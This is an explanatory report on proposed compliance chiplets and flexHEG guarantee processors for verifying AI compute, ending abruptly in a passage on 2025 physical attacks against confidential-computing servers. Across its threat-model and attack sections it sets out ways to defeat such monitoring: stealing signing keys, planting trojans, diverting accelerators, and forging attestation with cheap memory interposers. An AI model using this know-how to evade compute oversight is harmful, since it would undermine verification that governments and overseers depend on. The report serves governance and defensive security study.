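# Supply-chain risks of a compliance chiplet for AI accelerators: physical access, hardware trojans and vendor dependence

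## What a compliance chiplet is and who would have to trust it

A compliance chiplet is a small security chip that would sit beside an AI accelerator, observe what the accelerator does, and sign statements about that activity for an outside party to check. In some designs it could also stop the accelerator. Researchers have proposed the device, but nobody sells one. It is meant to let governments and companies that distrust each other check claims about large AI projects without giving one another access to their data centres, code and models. Whether it could do this depends largely on who designs, makes and installs the chip, and who guards it afterwards.

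### From die to data centre

An accelerator is a processor for AI workloads, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. It begins as a die, a small rectangle of silicon that a chip factory, called a foundry, makes from the designer's finished layout. One or more dies go into a sealed package that protects them and carries their electrical connections. A manufacturer solders the package to a circuit board, boards go into servers, and servers go into racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 accelerators along with host processors, network cards and switches (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

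A chiplet is a small die that a manufacturer makes separately and joins to others inside one package. The technique is already routine. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* lists high-bandwidth memory among the most widely adopted examples. This memory consists of several layers stacked on a base die, and the stack sits in the same package as the processor that uses it.

The most literal proposal for a compliance chiplet is Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, which would place an open-source "guarantee chiplet" underneath the memory stack. A model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its intermediate results pass through this memory, so a chiplet there could take snapshots of the memory, record the accelerator's instructions, or recompute a random sample of the calculations to check whether they match what the operator declared. Other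 designs put the same function on the accelerator die or on a separate card. The papers on flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) call the component a "guarantee processor" wherever it sits.

### Measuring, signing and stopping

Suppose two states agree to limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train any new model. Each chiplet would count the operations on its own accelerator. The chiplets would then exchange encrypted totals, add them up, and release one signed statement that the model's training stayed below the limit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) stress in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the exact count and the technical details never have to leave the machines.

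A compliance chiplet could also be able to stop the accelerator, though this is optional. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", under which a chip performs operations only while it holds a valid licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the switch into the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its accelerator unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. If the chiplet only signs, an owner who no longer cares what the verifier thinks can ignore it. Letting it block the accelerator gives someone else some control over the owner's machines, and the chiplet then needs much stronger protection against the owner.

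As of December 2026, no compliance chiplet exists, although the technologies it would combine do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some security features inside AI chips are common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity, but that many other verification devices have yet to be built or seriously tested. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power use from outside. Nvidia's H100 contains counters for arithmetic operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari rates tamper-resistant metering on the chip as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four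 years and wide deployment another four years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, a new group working on such designs, planned its first design profile for late 2026 and proof-of-concept systems after that.

No law requires a compliance chiplet either. The closest US proposal is the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill in November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). It covers where exported chips are, but not the work they do. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" is broad enough that periodic on-site audits would satisfy it (March committee version, quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

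### What a signature rests on

Everything a compliance chiplet reports would depend on the correctness of its root of trust, a small piece of hardware and fixed code. The root of trust protects a private key, a secret number the chip uses to sign its reports. It also performs secure boot, which means that at start-up it checks the signature on the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and runs only firmware that the authorised party has signed. Many chips add rollback protection, which rejects older firmware so that an owner cannot reinstall a version with a known flaw.

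In attestation, the step that involves the verifier, the chiplet produces a signed statement about its identity and the code it is running. In outline, the verifier first sends a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The chiplet computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its firmware, combines it with the random number and the claim about the workload, and signs the result. The verifier then checks the signature against the chiplet's public key and compares the hash with that of the firmware both sides approved.

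A valid signature proves only that someone with a listed key signed the message. An operator who copies the key out of the chip can sign anything, and a chip with an altered counter will produce valid signatures for false numbers. A false entry in the list of genuine keys would let an imitation chip pass as genuine. Petrie and Aarne point out that this list normally comes from the accelerator's manufacturer. For treaties, they propose that every party monitoring production publish its own list so that outsiders can compare them.

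*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the general point that attestation moves trust to the vendor, the verifier's independence and the handling of keys, without removing the need for it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) found the same dependence in the trusted execution environments that blockchain applications use. These are isolated areas of a processor that keep data from the machine's administrator. Their security assumes an honest manufacturer and no physical attack, and a compliance chiplet could not rely on either assumption.

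Dishonest manufacture usually means a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip. A trojan typically has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the harm it then does. In a compliance chiplet, the trigger might be a rare pattern in memory traffic, and the payload might stop a counter, leak the signing key or halt the accelerator. Until the trigger occurs, the chip can pass every functional test. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places this risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture, when the operator and the verifier may both be far away. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and concludes that no single one gives sufficient protection.

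### The parties and their opposite fears

Several companies handle an accelerator before it is used, and each has a different opportunity to undermine the compliance chiplet. In the system examined in TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, Nvidia designed the accelerators, Micron supplied the memory and ASRock built the server. The chip designer decides what the compliance chiplet can monitor, and often buys circuit blocks from other firms. The foundry could alter the layout it receives. The packager, which joins the dies, could substitute a different die. If the server maker fits the compliance device, it could divert some accelerators before doing so. Petrie and Aarne raise this danger for any design that adds the guarantee processor as a separate part.

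The next two parties are the operator, who owns or runs the accelerators and has physical access to them for years, and the verifier, who checks the operator's claims. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets a requirement for each. The operator must not be able to hide significant information from the monitoring device, and the verifier must not be able to use the device to extract the operator's secrets. The paper's device sits on a data centre's network cables, but the same requirements apply equally well to a compliance chiplet.

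While the verifier fears evasion, the operator fears the chiplet itself, because a device that can read an accelerator's memory can read a model worth billions. Ansari considers a device that sits between the accelerator and the outside world a single point of failure. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such hardware for surveillance, a fear that citizens might share. David Dalrymple (davidad), who originated the flexHEG concept, includes the operator's concerns in the specification, which requires that the hardware not compromise the owner's trust or contain a covert surveillance channel.

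One supplier would find it hard to win the trust of both the operator and the verifier. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain that runs through a few companies, chiefly Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML for equipment, most of them in the United States or allied countries. A Chinese operator would have obvious reasons to suspect a compliance chiplet from that chain, and an American verifier would have the same reasons to suspect one from a Chinese foundry. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the chain secured and monitored to the satisfaction of all relevant parties, which is hard to do when a foundry treats its process as a trade secret.

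The design can partly address some of the operator's fears. An open-source chiplet lets everyone inspect the plans, but inspecting them doesn't show whether the foundry followed them. Petrie and colleagues separate the guarantee processor from the circuit that destroys keys or disables the accelerator after tampering, so that nobody can trigger that circuit remotely. With their optional three-monthly update, however, whoever controls the updates could still stop a fleet of accelerators by withholding one. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which protects an operator from a single hostile state but offers less protection if the approving states are allies.

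### Four threat settings

How strong the chiplet must be depends on who attacks it and what they want. Petrie and Aarne distinguish four settings, and also separate covert adversaries, who cheat only if they can stay undetected, from overt ones, who are willing to cheat openly.

Under domestic oversight, a government checks AI companies in its own jurisdiction. The company is the likely attacker, and it would act covertly and involve few people, since any accomplice might become a whistleblower. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. If inspectors check devices at random for tampering, the company can alter devices only if the damage is hard to detect or if there are few enough to report as lost. A firmware flaw might suit the company better, because it could deny having known about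 the flaw.

In treaty verification, the attacker is the state being verified. It would still tamper covertly, because a state that breaks a treaty openly has nothing to conceal. But it could assign hundreds of specialists to the task, and it may have helped to design or manufacture the device. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure deliberately made vulnerable to one type of laser attack, a weakness the other parties might never find. The number of devices the state would have to tamper with depends on what it wants to hide. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as thousands of chips running for several months, so hiding a project of that size by tampering would require defeating the chiplet on thousands of accelerators.

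Treaty enforcement is harder because the chiplet must hold a state to a rule even after the state has decided to abandon it. The state may then attack the chiplet openly, without caring whether it leaves traces. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts searching for flaws, then a systematic effort to disable the mechanism on thousands or millions of accelerators. A tamper-evident enclosure, which leaves traces for an inspector to find, achieves little against an open attack. The enclosure has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects the intrusion and disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through. Under treaty enforcement, Petrie and Aarne also discuss the risk to operators that a rival state uses a backdoor for sabotage. The backdoor could shut accelerators down on a signal, or introduce small errors that slow a research programme without revealing their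 cause, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

In the last setting, the protection of AI systems, the operator becomes the defender, and the chiplet protects its models against foreign intelligence services, criminals or a rogue employee. A thief may need only one device if it holds a full set of weights. Petrie and Aarne do not sort these attackers into covert and overt, but that distinction matters less here because a thief still has the copy after the victim discovers the theft.

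### One device or thousands

Random inspection is far more likely to catch tampering with many devices than tampering with one. If an operator has altered a fraction $p$ of its devices and inspectors examine $k$ of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered device is about $1-(1-p)^k$. Cankaya and colleagues use this formula for spot checks on data-centre records. Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators over 56 days. If an operator altered that many devices in a fleet of 100,000 to hide a training run, inspectors who examined 150 would have a better than 95 per cent chance of picking an altered one. If the operator altered only one device, to steal a key or a model, the chance would be 0.15 per cent. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise tampering and that the operator cannot influence which devices they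 choose.

A tamper-evident chiplet that would be useless for guarding a secret might still be good enough to verify a limit on training. In all of their settings, Petrie and Aarne aim for deterrence rather than perfect security, meaning that cheating should not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances.

Having many devices protects the verifier only if an attacker must compromise each one separately, but a single firmware flaw may work on the whole fleet. A trojan in the foundry's masks, the templates that print the circuit, would be in every chip made from them. Shared secrets can also expose many devices at once. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that destroys a decryption key when someone opens it, leaving the accelerator without the firmware it needs to run. An attacker who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could revive every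 device. In their scheme for encrypted traffic between accelerators, one compromised guarantee processor could read or forge messages from each of the others whose keys it holds.

Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available using purely physical attacks. They cannot estimate the cost of repeating the attack on each additional device, which determines whether a fleet of thousands is any safer than a single chip.

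## The flexHEG proposal: fitting a new security chip into the accelerator supply chain

The flexHEG design pairs the guarantee processor with a secure enclosure to protect both it and the accelerator from physical tampering by the owner. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) put each accelerator in its own enclosure with its memory and one guarantee processor. They preferred a separate chip to a circuit inside the accelerator because outsiders could audit it without seeing the accelerator's proprietary design, and because the same chip could work with several makes of accelerator. The drawback is that accelerators could be diverted before the chip is attached.

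The 2025 papers allow more variation in the design. Petrie and colleagues would let several accelerators share one enclosure and one guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne also consider new firmware for the small processors that accelerators already contain. They keep the guarantee processor and the enclosure independent, partly so that different parties can make them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since each would want an enclosure that the other cannot open. Aarne and Petrie would not divide the guarantee processors this way, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's machines.

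### The interlock

A guarantee processor that sits beside the accelerator depends on information from other components. In the interlock variant, Petrie and Aarne instead place it on the data path, so data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. The guarantee processor can then record, encrypt or block the traffic. The accelerator can remain a black box, so its designer has less to disclose.

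A large training run spreads over thousands of accelerators, each of which appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so checking a limit on training operations requires a count that follows the data from machine to machine. Petrie and Aarne sketch how this could work. The operator first switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock then creates a new session number and sets its count to zero. When an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log of every session that contributed to the data and how many operations each performed. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure wherever both list the same session.

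Keeping a separate entry for each session prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each machine kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

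An operator might still carry the results of one run into the next by disguising them as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock hash incoming data and then require either an auditor's approval or a long delay before the data is used. They estimate that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take at least 30 months if every run had to stop at 10<sup>26</sup> and outside data had to wait three months.

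The scheme assumes that each interlock has a count of its own accelerator's operations, which the traffic doesn't directly reveal. The count has to come from the accelerator's counters, the instructions sent to it or its power use. A falsified counter reading would therefore corrupt the total, unless the guarantee processor could check the reading by repeating some of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to check one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, which requires about half a per cent of a Blackwell's computing power.

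### Where the guarantee processor could sit

An interlock has to keep up with the data passing through it. On an Nvidia H100, about 3,000 gigabytes a second move to and from memory. NVLink, which connects neighbouring accelerators, carries up to 900, and PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads to the wider network, carries 128. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the memory traffic would take the equivalent of 11 per cent of the accelerator's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for NVLink and 0.5 per cent for PCIe.

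| Position | What it can read | Data rate | Difficulty of feeding it false data | Whose cooperation it needs | Fits existing boards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Instructions, memory and internal state | Highest, depending on the circuits it monitors | Very hard, since the signals stay inside the die | Accelerator designer and foundry | Only as new firmware |
| Chiplet in the package | Whatever the designer routes through it | Up to about 3,000 GB/s if it carries H100 memory traffic | Hard, since the wires run inside a sealed package | Accelerator designer, foundry and packager | No |
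| Memory stack | Weights and intermediate results | About 3,000 GB/s across an H100's stacks | Hard for the memory's own contents | Memory maker and accelerator designer | No |
| Network card | Traffic leaving the server, and memory through direct reads | About 100 GB/s on a recent Nvidia card | Hard for network traffic, easier for memory reads | Card maker and data-centre operator | Often |
| Server-management module | Power use, and possibly memory through direct reads | Off the main data path | Easiest | Server maker and operator | Often |

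A chiplet in the strict sense can be added to an accelerator only during packaging, because adding another die is impractical once the package is sealed and soldered to a board. Existing boards can take only a separate chip, a card or a plug-in module, so any retrofit has to work with the connections the board exposes.

A guarantee processor could best monitor the accelerator from the accelerator die itself, and part of the necessary hardware may already be there. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia accelerator contains 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which run a management system with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. New firmware could turn that system into a guarantee processor without a new chip. But only the manufacturer can sign such firmware, and outside auditors would struggle to confirm what it does on a proprietary chip.

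The memory stack is a compromise between access and independence. High-bandwidth memory is hard to manufacture. All leading accelerators use it, and it is simpler than many other parts of the system, so one design could work in different makes of accelerator. In April 2025 these stacks had little or no programmable computing ability, although Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add some.

Petrie and Aarne recommend the network card to developers who do not have an accelerator designer's help. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary in its cloud servers and fits them to its versions of Nvidia's NVL72 rack. Recent cards also contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. Petrie and Aarne say the main obstacle is that large cloud companies have built their own network management around such cards and would find them costly to replace.

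The network card also cannot observe traffic within an NVL72 rack, because the rack's 72 accelerators exchange data through NVLink switches that bypass the cards. A training run on 2,000 accelerators has to send data between racks, where the cards can observe it, but a smaller job, such as adapting an existing model, might fit inside one rack. To monitor that job, the card would have to read the accelerators' memory over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify these reads because they pass through several other components. When they wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects data while an accelerator works on it, also blocked such reads by third-party devices.

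The server-management module would be easier to replace, because the accelerator's performance depends on it less. It already has access to information such as the board's power use, but it is off the main data path and its readings are easier to fake. In general, the positions that provide better evidence are harder for outsiders to fill without help from a handful of companies.

### From design block to spare part

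Many parties would handle a guarantee processor before and after it was joined to an accelerator. Some of the checks along the way are routine in the chip industry, but others are only proposals, particularly those that Aarne and Petrie assign to an international body or to inspectors from the major states.

**Licensed design blocks.** The chip's designer would build it partly from existing circuit blocks, such as a processor core, an encryption engine and a random-number generator. A supplier could hide a flaw in one of these, and licensing terms may prevent the buyer from inspecting all of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest surveying open-source designs such as OpenTitan as a starting point, but a published design could still contain hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. They want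 rival states to review the design together and justify each choice in detail.

Design software from a few companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, converts the chip's design into logic gates and then into a physical layout. A compromised program could insert circuitry that the designer never wrote. Engineers routinely run equivalence checks, which prove mathematically that the gates perform the same function as the original code, and using a checker from another supplier would guard against a single compromised program. These checks cover only the circuit's logical function, so they would miss a change that leaks a key through small variations in power use.

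The foundry or a specialist mask shop turns the layout into masks, and either could alter the layout data first. Mask makers already compare finished masks with the layout file to find defects. An inspector looking for deliberate changes would need an independent copy of that file. The comparison is also harder because the foundry normally adjusts the shapes to compensate for optical distortion, so even a mask with no malicious changes differs from the designer's layout.

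**Fabrication.** The foundry might produce an altered chip, or make extra chips without recording them. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the foundry's machines to the approved design, so that any change would need authorisation from an international representative. They would also add cameras, background checks and resident staff from each major bloc. Trade secrets would be less of an obstacle if the guarantee processor were a separate chip. It can be much slower than an accelerator, so the parties could choose an older factory with fewer secrets to protect. A guarantee processor on the accelerator die would have to be made in the accelerator's advanced factory.

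**Test.** A foundry or testing company checks the dies for accidental defects, not for trojans. Testers also use special access to the chip's internals, which an attacker could exploit later unless it is permanently disabled. Aarne and Petrie propose that someone other than the manufacturer do the testing, and that chips from each production line go to randomly chosen facilities. They also propose examining about one finished device in a thousand in depth, which gives a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Rejected chips need as much attention as good ones, because a chip marked as scrap may still work and could be taken out of the building.

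If a factory generates the private keys and writes them into the chips, it can keep copies. It is safer for each chip to generate its own key pair and reveal only the public key, provided its random-number generator is sound. The factory could still add false entries to the list of genuine public keys. Inspectors could catch a crude attempt by checking that the list contains exactly as many keys as there are good chips.

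**Packaging.** TSMC packages many of Nvidia's accelerators, and specialist companies such as ASE and Amkor do similar work. A packager could substitute a die or change the wiring between the guarantee chiplet and the accelerator. After assembly, the chiplet can prove that its key is present by answering a cryptographic challenge, but this doesn't prove that it is wired as designed. X-ray images of sample packages would show the number and position of the dies. Finer imaging could trace the wiring, but it usually destroys the package.

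During board assembly, an electronics manufacturer solders the accelerator package to a circuit board. If the design uses a separate guarantee processor, the manufacturer may fit that chip too. The manufacturer could leave a second route to the accelerator that bypasses the interlock. Inspectors could check for this by comparing photographs, X-rays and electrical measurements of the board with those of an approved board. If the enclosure surrounds the board, they have to do this before the manufacturer closes the enclosure.

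During shipping, freight companies and distributors could steal devices, swap them or give an attacker unsupervised access to them. Aarne and Petrie propose moving devices between facilities in secure, tamper-evident packaging. They would also assign each customer a random selection of devices, so that an attacker who had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it. A registry would record who owns each device and, ideally, where it is.

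**Installation.** The server builder and the operator's technicians install the equipment, and the operator is the party under inspection. They could leave the guarantee processor disconnected or add an undeclared link between two clusters. In Petrie and Aarne's encrypted version, the operator first declares a map of permitted connections, and each guarantee processor sends its keys only to approved devices. An undeclared machine could then intercept the traffic but not read it. Inspectors would still have to check, in person or with cameras, for connections that bypass the guarantee processor.

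**Repair and spares.** Accelerators need maintenance throughout their working lives, mostly on the operator's premises. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Not every fault requires a new part, but frequent repairs give an operator many excuses to open equipment and report accelerators as dead. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They would also make each device record when it was switched off, and require the operator to explain the gaps. Petrie and Aarne consider sealing spare accelerators inside a larger enclosure from the start, so that technicians can leave broken ones in place. Spare parts on a shelf would need the same registration as installed ones, or they could supply an unmonitored cluster.

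Aarne and Petrie believe that even an imperfect version of their production controls would probably make subverting production harder than some other attack. This is plausible for an attacker inside one factory, who would also have to corrupt the machines, the random routing and the later examination. The controls are weaker against a flaw in the approved design, because every chip would match the design and pass examination. They also do little to stop the theft of accelerators before they receive their guarantee processors.

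### Accelerators that leave before the device is fitted

Diverting accelerators requires no skill in attacking chips, only a place to run them that inspectors do not know about. Random inspection of declared devices cannot find diverted accelerators, however many devices inspectors examine, because those accelerators were never declared.

A large AI model can be trained on a small share of the world's accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. If the figure was two million, the 2,048 accelerators that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model were about 0.1 per cent of the total. A packager that scraps 2 per cent of its output but reports 3 per cent could set aside one accelerator in every hundred without leaving an obvious gap in its accounts.

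The location of the guarantee processor determines how long thieves have to steal accelerators that lack it. If it is on the accelerator die, the same masks print both, so no unrestricted version exists to steal unless the foundry deliberately makes one. If it is a separate chiplet, thieves could steal bare accelerator dies in the short gap between the foundry and the packager, but the dies would be useless without memory and access to an advanced packaging plant. If it is on a network card or plug-in module, the gap lasts until someone installs it, and a stolen accelerator is a finished product that can run with an ordinary card instead. This is a strong argument for a chiplet over a retrofit, even where both could take the same measurements.

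The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues suggests pairing the chips cryptographically, so that an accelerator will not operate without its particular guarantee processor. The accelerator's designer would have to build in this dependence, so most accelerators already in use could not be paired this way. The report lists secure pairing as an open research question. Repairs are one reason it is difficult. If a guarantee processor fails, the owner also loses an expensive accelerator unless somebody has the authority to pair it with a new guarantee processor, and an attacker could steal or misuse that authority.

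Otherwise the verifier has to count the dies. Inspectors could check that the number leaving the foundry matches the total of fitted devices, spares and scrap they have seen destroyed. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so tracking new chips is easier than finding those already sold. Aarne and Petrie propose registering older accelerators too, with random inspections to check that the registered owner still has them and has not combined them into a large cluster. Without such a registry, an operator could do forbidden work on its older machines while complying on the new ones.

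### What a lost package costs

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Fitting duplicate security components from rival blocs would add to the cost, but they think an increase in overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent would not be fatal to the proposal.

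Adding a chiplet can raise costs because a fault in attaching it can ruin the whole package. Each additional die requires another assembly step, during which a connection can fail or the package can warp. By then, the package may already contain an expensive accelerator and its memory.

To illustrate with invented prices, suppose each package contains $10,000 worth of dies, memory and labour, and adding the chiplet ruins 1 per cent of packages. For every 100 packages started, 99 survive, and the one that failed adds about $101 to the cost of each survivor. A budget of 1–2 per cent of the package's cost would be $100 to $200, so this loss would use up at least half of it, and possibly all, before anyone had paid for the chiplet, its testing or the enclosure. The same loss would take about a fifth of a 5 per cent budget and a twentieth of a 20 per cent budget.

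The result depends on what the percentage refers to. Petrie and Aarne state their cost goal relative to the whole data centre, so if packages account for half of that cost, the same loss adds 0.5 per cent instead of 1. The order of assembly can matter even more. If the manufacturer instead puts a guarantee chiplet under each of eight $500 memory stacks and tests the stacks before they enter the package, a 1 per cent loss at that stage would cost about $5 per stack, or $40 per package. A fault that appeared only after final assembly would still ruin the whole package.

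### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor as a reusable circuit block would take 10–40 person-years, and studying existing network cards another two to four. Adapting tamper-evident enclosures would take two to ten more, and writing the software that records and checks workloads roughly 30 to 40. The total is about 40 to 90 person-years, as part of a programme for which they propose $10 million to $100 million in funding. These sums are small by the standards of the accelerator industry. Access to proprietary hardware and working data centres may be harder to obtain than the money.

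The early prototypes avoid the hardest parts of the supply chain. The proof of concept that accompanied the 2024 report used off-the-shelf components and was meant to cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its developers did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Like the later power-measuring prototype, it could be used to test measurement and software, but not manufacturing yield, key loading or diversion in volume production.

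Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated hardware would displace the old generation from frontier AI development 3.7–7.9 years after a manufacturer starts serious work. They allow 1–4 years for manufacturers to change all the leading accelerator designs and 2.7–3.9 years for the new accelerators to replace the old ones, a range they take from an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. They think a firmware update or retrofit could be deployed in 2–4 years if integration with existing machines proves straightforward.

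Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They estimate a lead time of 1–3 years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers, and elsewhere divide the work into one or two years of development and a year of mass production and fitting. For new chips they estimate 2–5 years, including the time for those chips to become a large share of the total.

| Route | Estimate | If work began in January 2027 |
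|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware displaces older accelerators (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| Straightforward firmware update or retrofit (Petrie and Aarne) | 2–4 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers (Scher and Thiergart) | 1–3 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| New, more secure chips become a large share of the total (Scher and Thiergart) | 2–5 years | 2029 to 2032 |

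Much of the disagreement comes from different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume a global effort comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2–4 years applies only if integration is easy. If it is not, they expect deployment to wait until accelerator designers include the device themselves.

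The two papers also differ on how quickly new accelerators make old ones unimportant. Scher and Thiergart say only that this takes more than a year. Petrie and Aarne report that the installed computing power of Nvidia accelerators was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If that pace continued and every new accelerator carried a guarantee processor, the old ones would still provide 43 per cent of the total after one year, about 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that slower growth would lengthen the wait.

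Even 4 per cent might be enough for a large secret project, since old accelerators keep working as their share shrinks. Petrie and Aarne originally wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. For a new chip that date has effectively passed, because even if manufacturers began in January 2027, the shortest estimate for changing their designs would put the first devices in 2028. A retrofit could reach machines already running, but Scher and Thiergart point out that someone has to find them first. They would rely on owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and expect this to be less reliable than fitting the device at the factory.

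## Confidential-computing servers: what physical access exposed in 2025

Cloud companies already run servers that do part of a compliance chiplet's job. In what the industry calls confidential computing, a server signs statements about the software it is running, so that a customer can check the machine without trusting its owner. In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that defeated this check on Intel and AMD servers. All three required physical access to the server. The equipment cost less than €50 for one attack and less than $1,000 for each of the others.

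*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that secure enclaves separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. In an ordinary cloud, the company with physical access has a reputation to protect and little to gain from attacking its customers. In a compliance scheme, the operator has both physical access to the server and the strongest motive to falsify its reports.

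### How a server proves what it is running

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. The protected data is unencrypted inside the processor, where access controls keep other software away from it. The processor encrypts the data before sending it to main memory, which sits on separate modules that plug into slots on the circuit board.

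Intel builds a unique root key into each of its processors. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram et al., 2025) describes how the processor derives a certification key from this root key. The certification key certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports. Intel keeps a copy of each root key so that it can derive the matching certification key and issue a certificate for it. A verifier therefore relies on Intel to protect its copies, as well as on the processor to protect the original.

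Nvidia extends the protection to its accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the accelerator starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its PCIe link to the processor. In a server with several accelerators, the system also encrypts the NVLink connections between them. Ansari had considered the lack of multi-accelerator support the main obstacle to using this technology to verify large training runs.

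The verifier receives one report from the processor about the software in the virtual machine and another from the accelerator. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the accelerator's report traces back to Nvidia through a chain of certificates. The verifier also compares the accelerator's driver and firmware with reference values from an Nvidia service. Both reports matter because the software that gives the accelerator its work runs on the processor.

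Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are already working on ways to check AI development by using this technology to produce a credible record of how a model was trained. Such a record needs no new chip, but it is credible only if the processor's attestation key stays secret.

### What the researchers obtained

In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had already shown that an attacker with access to the connection between processor and memory could learn an enclave's secrets from the pattern of memory addresses, which the processor did not encrypt. Equipment for such attacks reportedly cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves often argued that physical attacks needed a well-funded laboratory.

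The BadRAM attack made that argument much weaker. It cost about $10 and needed one-time access to a memory module. It made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which broke SEV-SNP's attestation (De Meulemeester 2025, *BadRAM*). AMD responded with a check for such duplicate addresses.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham, got past that defence. A small device between the memory module and its slot creates the duplicates while the server is running, after the start-up check. According to KU Leuven, the device costs less than €50, and the attack requires only brief physical access and leaves no trace. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that they could read and change any data in SGX's protected memory. On AMD servers with the latest firmware, they could forge attestation reports and plant lasting backdoors in protected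 virtual machines.

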